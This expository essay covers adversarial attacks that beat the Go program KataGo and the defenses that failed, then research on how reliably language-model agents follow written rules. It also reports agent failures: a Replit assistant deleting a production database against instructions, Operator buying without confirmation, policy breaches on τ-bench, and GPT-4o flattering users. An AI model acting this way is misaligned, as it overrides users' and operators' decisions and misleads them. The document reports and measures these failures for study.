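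One member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. On an online Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, a version of KataGo. Pelrine then won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

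Pelrine could not have predicted all of KataGo's moves, but could predict that it would neglect the ring. The Deep Blue argument, as people often use it, leaves out the possibility that someone who cannot foresee a stronger player's good moves may still be able to foresee a particular kind of mistake.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs.

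### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94.1 percent of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

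Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The second was a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, learns a local test of group safety that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

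New attackers beat all three:

| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
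| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

The defenses did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing power they required. The freshly trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 percent of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a 27 percent win rate at 65,536 visits for the attack in the first row. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be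 practical. The later results neither confirm this nor rule it out. But the attackers usually needed only a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender, 6 percent for the gift attack.

In the arms race, each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games, and it also beat all the earlier attackers, but then it lost to a slightly different ring. Human players see only subtle differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against. Defending was hard for the programs because they learned to handle each variant without learning the general idea, which a beginner can pick up in conversation.

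The transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training caused it, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that neither side tries to create. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks or a population of different opponents.

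### A champion with a two-stone start

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. According to the 羊城晚报 newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

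Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He opened the second game with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan could work only if KataGo followed the sequence, so Shin had to foresee many of a stronger player's moves. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*.

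These wins show how hard it is to apply a forecast to new conditions. They don't contradict KataGo's rating, which is for games that start even. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin began the last game with a 99 percent chance of winning. Such figures normally come from a Go program and are based on both sides playing about as well as the program does. Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap. His own expectations also changed. Before the match he aimed to win all three games, but after the first he thought that winning even one would be difficult.

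### What the record could not show

The forecast that KataGo would win was accurate for the opponents it was based on, human professionals and programs trained in similar ways. It failed against a different kind of opponent, and nothing in the earlier results indicated that it would. Players had used KataGo as a partner and teacher for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the cyclic weakness in that time.

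They had been sure that some weakness existed, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. The standard measure of such weakness is *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against a given player than against a perfect one. Researchers can calculate it exactly for some small games, but in Go a successful attack gives only a lower bound. A failed attack shows very little, since another attacker may find a way to win.

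KataGo chooses only among legal moves, which puts a simple bound on its behavior. Nobody had a comparable bound on how badly it could play, and its developers learned of the cyclic weakness only after an attacker had found it.

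## Language-model agents under written instructions

Players could judge KataGo only by its record, because nobody had written down how it should play. Companies that sell language models do write down how the models should behave, often at length and in plain English. A *language model* is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and a *language-model agent* is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. Although anyone can read the agent's instructions, the network that responds to them is as unreadable as KataGo's.

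### Executing a rule and responding to a text

Suppose an airline requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. A programmer can build this rule into the refund system, which then checks every amount and rejects unapproved refunds above the limit, whatever the customer argues. The preconditions in a method library and the mode rules in an autopilot work the same way, because the machine carries out the rule that people wrote.

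The airline can also put the rule in the agent's *prompt*, the text the model receives before it starts. Software cuts this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. The network uses these numbers and the rest of the conversation to compute a probability for each possible next token. The rule makes the tokens of a $600 refund less likely, but no step of the computation has to compare the amount with 500, and the probability of the refund does not fall to zero. If the agent broke the rule in one of every thousand conversations, an airline with 10,000 conversations a day could expect about ten such refunds daily.

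Developers also train models to follow written principles. Typically, the model answers many requests, a second model grades the answers against the principles, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-graded answers more likely. The finished model may never receive the principles as input. Its behavior depends on how the grading model interpreted them and on which situations came up in training.

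Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, contrast language models with older expert systems, which reasoned with explicit rules that people could inspect. A language model may also write out its reasoning, but even when its answer is correct, the steps can be unsound or misrepresent how the model reached it.

A person who reads an agent's instructions can often work out what it should do, but not whether it will do it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins with agents that acted against their instructions. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to leave it alone. OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without the user's confirmation.

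### Fifteen models, five runs each

To measure such failures rather than collect stories about them, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the team used its validation set of 165 questions. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with simulated customers who want refunds or booking changes. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

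Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. From all these runs it calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures capture | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Repeatability, which is not one of the four |
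| Robustness | Whether the success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Outcome predictability under changed conditions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on the tasks the agent solves, and how far off it is overall | Outcome predictability, with the agent as the observer |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a stated constraint, and how harmful the breaches are | Bounded competence, but only as an observed rate |

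"Predictability" has a narrow meaning here. After the agent finishes a task, the team asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and the agent is predictable if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80. None of the twelve concerns whether anyone can read how the agent decides or involves an observer who forecasts its next action.

For a task that the agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, *outcome consistency* is

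(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. At a success rate of 0.9 the score is 0.64, and at 0.5 it is 0. The score is calculated by dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when the success rate *p* is one half, and subtracting the quotient from 1. This simplifies to (2*p* − 1)². An earlier version of the measure estimated the variance differently and gave zero to every task with mixed results, until readers spotted the mistake.

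With only five runs, luck raises the scores a little. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would sometimes succeed or fail in all five runs, and would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The team compared routes by their mix of actions and by the order of those actions. Suppose an agent's actions are "search, open, search, answer" in one run and "search, search, open, answer" in the next. The runs get full marks for mix because only the order differs. They get 0.5 for order because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits.

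### Accuracy nearly doubled and consistency stood still

The Princeton team's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has a page for each agent on each benchmark, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The table compares two OpenAI models with Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small Anthropic model that had the lowest accuracy of the 15.

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Same result | Same mix of actions | Same order of actions |
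|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its results were hardly more repeatable, and the steps it took were slightly less repeatable. Its repeatability score of 0.60 for results means that two runs on the same question ended differently about a quarter of the time. On τ-bench, this happened about one time in nine.

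Claude 3 Haiku had one of the highest scores on GAIA for repeating its results because it nearly always failed. The three agents that solved the most questions, between 73 and 79 percent, scored no higher, at 0.83 or 0.84. They were less consistent in the order of their actions, scoring between 0.61 and 0.74. Like the BDI agents with their many plans, they got fairly consistent results through different sequences of actions.

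All 15 agents were more consistent across runs in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this the "what but not when" pattern and suspect a weakness in planning. The inputs an agent gives its tools, such as search terms, may vary even more than the order, so an agent can call the same tools in the same order and still book a different flight. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a study of six models on 19 tasks, in which repeated runs had a similarity of about 0.87 in tool order but only about 0.69 in tool inputs.

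Taken together, the measures of consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly over two years of model releases. They improved modestly on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and barely on GAIA, where it browses the open web. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task, so its behavior varies more.

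This gap may not close without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are far from that limit and that developers keep building harder tests. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent that always fails on the same ones, but not from one that fails on a different set each time. Variety can also be useful, for example in brainstorming, so a low score for repeating the same route is not always a fault.

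The results cover two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and another setup might give different scores. Rabanser and colleagues also had to close several loopholes in GAIA after finding that agents could access the correct answers, some of which were on public websites.

### What an agent's confidence adds

Consistency scores also show how well anyone could forecast an agent's success. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, the best advance forecast has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of *p*(1 − *p*), which also appears in the consistency formula. Averaging this over tasks, with a correction for having only five runs, gives the lowest score a forecaster could reach if they knew every task's exact success rate. The table compares that limit for GPT-5.5 with the scores for the agent's own confidence and for a constant forecast equal to its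 accuracy.

| Forecast | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| The same probability for every task | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The agent's own confidence, stated afterwards | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The exact success rate of each task | 0.13 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.5's failures are far from random. Its consistency on GAIA was 0.60, but it would have been about 0.25 if the agent had had the same chance of success on every question. Someone who has watched it attempt a τ-bench task many times can forecast the next attempt well. The agent's own confidence ratings predict success little better than a forecast that gives every task the same chance, even though the agent gives them after finishing the task.

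Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a result. An agent may be too confident overall, a problem they found has lessened in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Or it may give similar confidence ratings to tasks it solves and tasks it fails, a problem that has lessened on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. In the second case, the ratings may be right on average, but users can't use them to tell which answers to check.

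### How often agents break written rules

Another model measured safety by checking the transcripts for breaches of stated constraints. On τ-bench, the agent had to verify customers' identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorized changes and resist pressure to bend the airline's policy. GPT-5.5 committed no breach in 94 percent of tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku in 36 percent. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

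A record of 94 percent is a great improvement, but it does not limit what the agent can do, as the refund system's built-in $500 limit does. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the model that looked for breaches can also make mistakes.

Pan and colleagues recommend combining written instructions with enforced limits. A company can give its agent a written operating procedure, like one for a human operator, that lists permitted tools, forbidden actions and conditions for asking for help. It should then turn that procedure into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. They advise specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account.

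Such checks can also make an agent's sequence of actions more consistent. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* describes an experiment in which the model had to write a plan in a fixed format before using any tool. Ordinary software checked the format, rejected plans that did not fit, and asked for another. By the paper's measures, repeated runs became identical in all four test conditions, and the agent succeeded more often.

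### Steady averages, changing results

The 15 models do not include the newest ones. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild a circuit after experimenting with its pins, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 twice on each of 18 tasks. Without guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 tasks on both attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. With guidance, GPT-6 Astra passed 7 and Claude Opus 5.5 again passed 6. These counts reflect ability as well as consistency, but scores on the two attempts at the same task also differed, by an average of 15 or 16 percentage points without guidance and 7 to 11 points with it.

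Averages over many tasks are much steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, repeated its whole test three times with GPT-5.4. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

An agent's average success rate can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of a baseline agent on the same 100 tasks with the same prompts. The agent solved 88 tasks in the first run and 91 in the second, but 15 results changed, because it failed six tasks it had solved before and solved nine it had failed. Using each task's first result to predict its second would have been right for 85 tasks, fewer than the 91 from predicting success every time.

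An agent can also be consistent when it retries one task but inconsistent across different tasks, as *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes. Someone who has learned how such an agent handles one refund may not be able to predict how it will handle a cancellation.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

Rabanser and colleagues had tried to remove the most obvious source of variation. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. The researchers set it to zero wherever the provider allowed, which excluded reasoning models. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

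Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 test in which the AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

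The cause is the same rounding that can undermine proofs about networks. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order of addition affects the total, and a network adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and from then on the model continues a different text.

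The order of addition depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. When there are many requests, the software can give each core a whole sum, but when there are few, it splits a single sum among several cores to keep them all busy, and the partial totals combine in a different order. Many engineers had blamed the processors, which split the work among many cores that may finish in any order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations a language model uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot control what other people send.

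The company rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix was still slower than the usual software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes applying the same idea to another system for running language models.

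The fix makes it possible to predict the model's answer by running a copy of it. A second run now matches the first every time, whereas before it would have matched any given answer less than 8 percent of the time. The fix doesn't help a person who only reads the prompt. They still can't tell from "Tell me about Richard Feynman" whether the answer will contain "Queens" or "New York City", and the only practical way to find out is to run the model.

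Repeatability of this kind is also lost when the input changes. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded GAIA questions without changing their meaning, GPT-5.2 solved about a quarter fewer of them. An agent on the open web rarely receives the same input twice, because pages may change between runs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

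### Searching a specification for conflicts

A program can check the amount of a refund or the format of a plan. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether an answer is honest, balanced or kind, so developers describe such behavior in prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's *constitution* are the best-known examples. Such documents contain many principles, which sometimes conflict.

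Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for these conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a manager who will address the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50 percent. Doing what the manager asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

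Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the ratings measured how much the models disagreed. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 caused significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 caused disagreement among most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. A more informative test used five OpenAI models, all trained toward the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave the full spec to three models from different companies and had them judge the five answers to each request by majority vote. The researchers reasoned that if five very different answers all violate the spec, the spec is probably at fault, since a clear and coherent one should permit at least one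 of them.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Five models from one company might also fail in the same way because they learned the same mistake, so Zhang and colleagues read examples and found real contradictions. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to avoid harm. If a request could serve either research or an attack, and the text doesn't list the risk, both answering and refusing break a principle.

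Other examples show how little a reader can learn from the text about what a model will do. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Anyone who had seen a few of these refusals could have predicted the next, but a reader of the Model Spec might well have expected an essay, because under the Model Spec, models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun at home. The judges found every answer compliant, though only some of the models also suggested other ways to stay safe.

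The judges also interpreted the text differently. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48 percent, while the other two objected to about 36 percent. One dispute concerned parents who wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

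These scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the failure rates do not indicate how often models fail in everyday use. They do show that a person who knows the Model Spec thoroughly could not always work out what it requires, let alone what the model will do.

### Testing models against their developers' own texts

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, set a minimum standard. A developer's model should satisfy the developer's own text when another copy of that model, or a sibling, acts as the judge. They split each text into single statements and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test requests for each one. They then calculated how often the answers complied:

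| Developer | Text | Statements | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 76% |
| Google | Rules for the Sparrow chatbot, 2022 | 23 | 64% |

The gaps between the companies are hard to interpret because the texts differ in difficulty, and Google's rules came from an earlier research project, not from the Gemini models in the test. Ahmed and colleagues also chose requests to cover a range of difficulty. The more basic finding is that every company's models often departed from its text, as judged by that company's own models.

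The wording caused some of these departures. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also admit its lack of training and give only generic advice. When test requests described an emergency, models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for giving detailed instructions, even though most people would want them. The judges found a more precise statement easier to apply. The Model Spec calls for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching, and the judges could easily tell that GPT-4.1 usually complied and that the longer refusals from Anthropic's models did not.

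OpenAI has since published compliance rates from its own tests of the Model Spec. The rates were 72 percent for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI wrote both the Model Spec and the tests, and its scores aren't comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues, but the overall improvement is plausible. An observer who predicts that the newer model will comply will be right more often, but still wrong about one time in eight on such tests.

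### What a written text is good for

Even if these texts forecast behavior poorly, the strongest reason to write them is that they define what counts as an error. Pan and colleagues argue that nobody can make a meaningful claim about reliability without first defining failure. An agent's success rate can be calculated only after someone has decided which results are wrong, and for conversation these texts can supply that decision.

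Rabanser and colleagues describe a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline's written policy did not allow refunds after travel. Someone who had read the policy would not have predicted the chatbot's answer, but could see at once that it was wrong. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the company to pay damages.

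In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI had opposed such behavior in its published Model Spec, so critics did not have to argue about whether the flattery was intended, as they might have without a published text. OpenAI traced the change to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training.

Publishing a specification lets other researchers run their own tests against it, as Zhang and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company announced that it was placing the document in the public domain and releasing its test prompts.

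A specification defines errors only as well as it is worded. Under the passage about emergencies, good first-aid advice counts as a violation, and a developer who trained a model to satisfy the judges would make the model worse. But a reader can find that fault and propose a better sentence, which nobody can do with a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between judges to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example. Changing a passage takes a minute, but the developers then have to train the model on the new version and test it again because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply.
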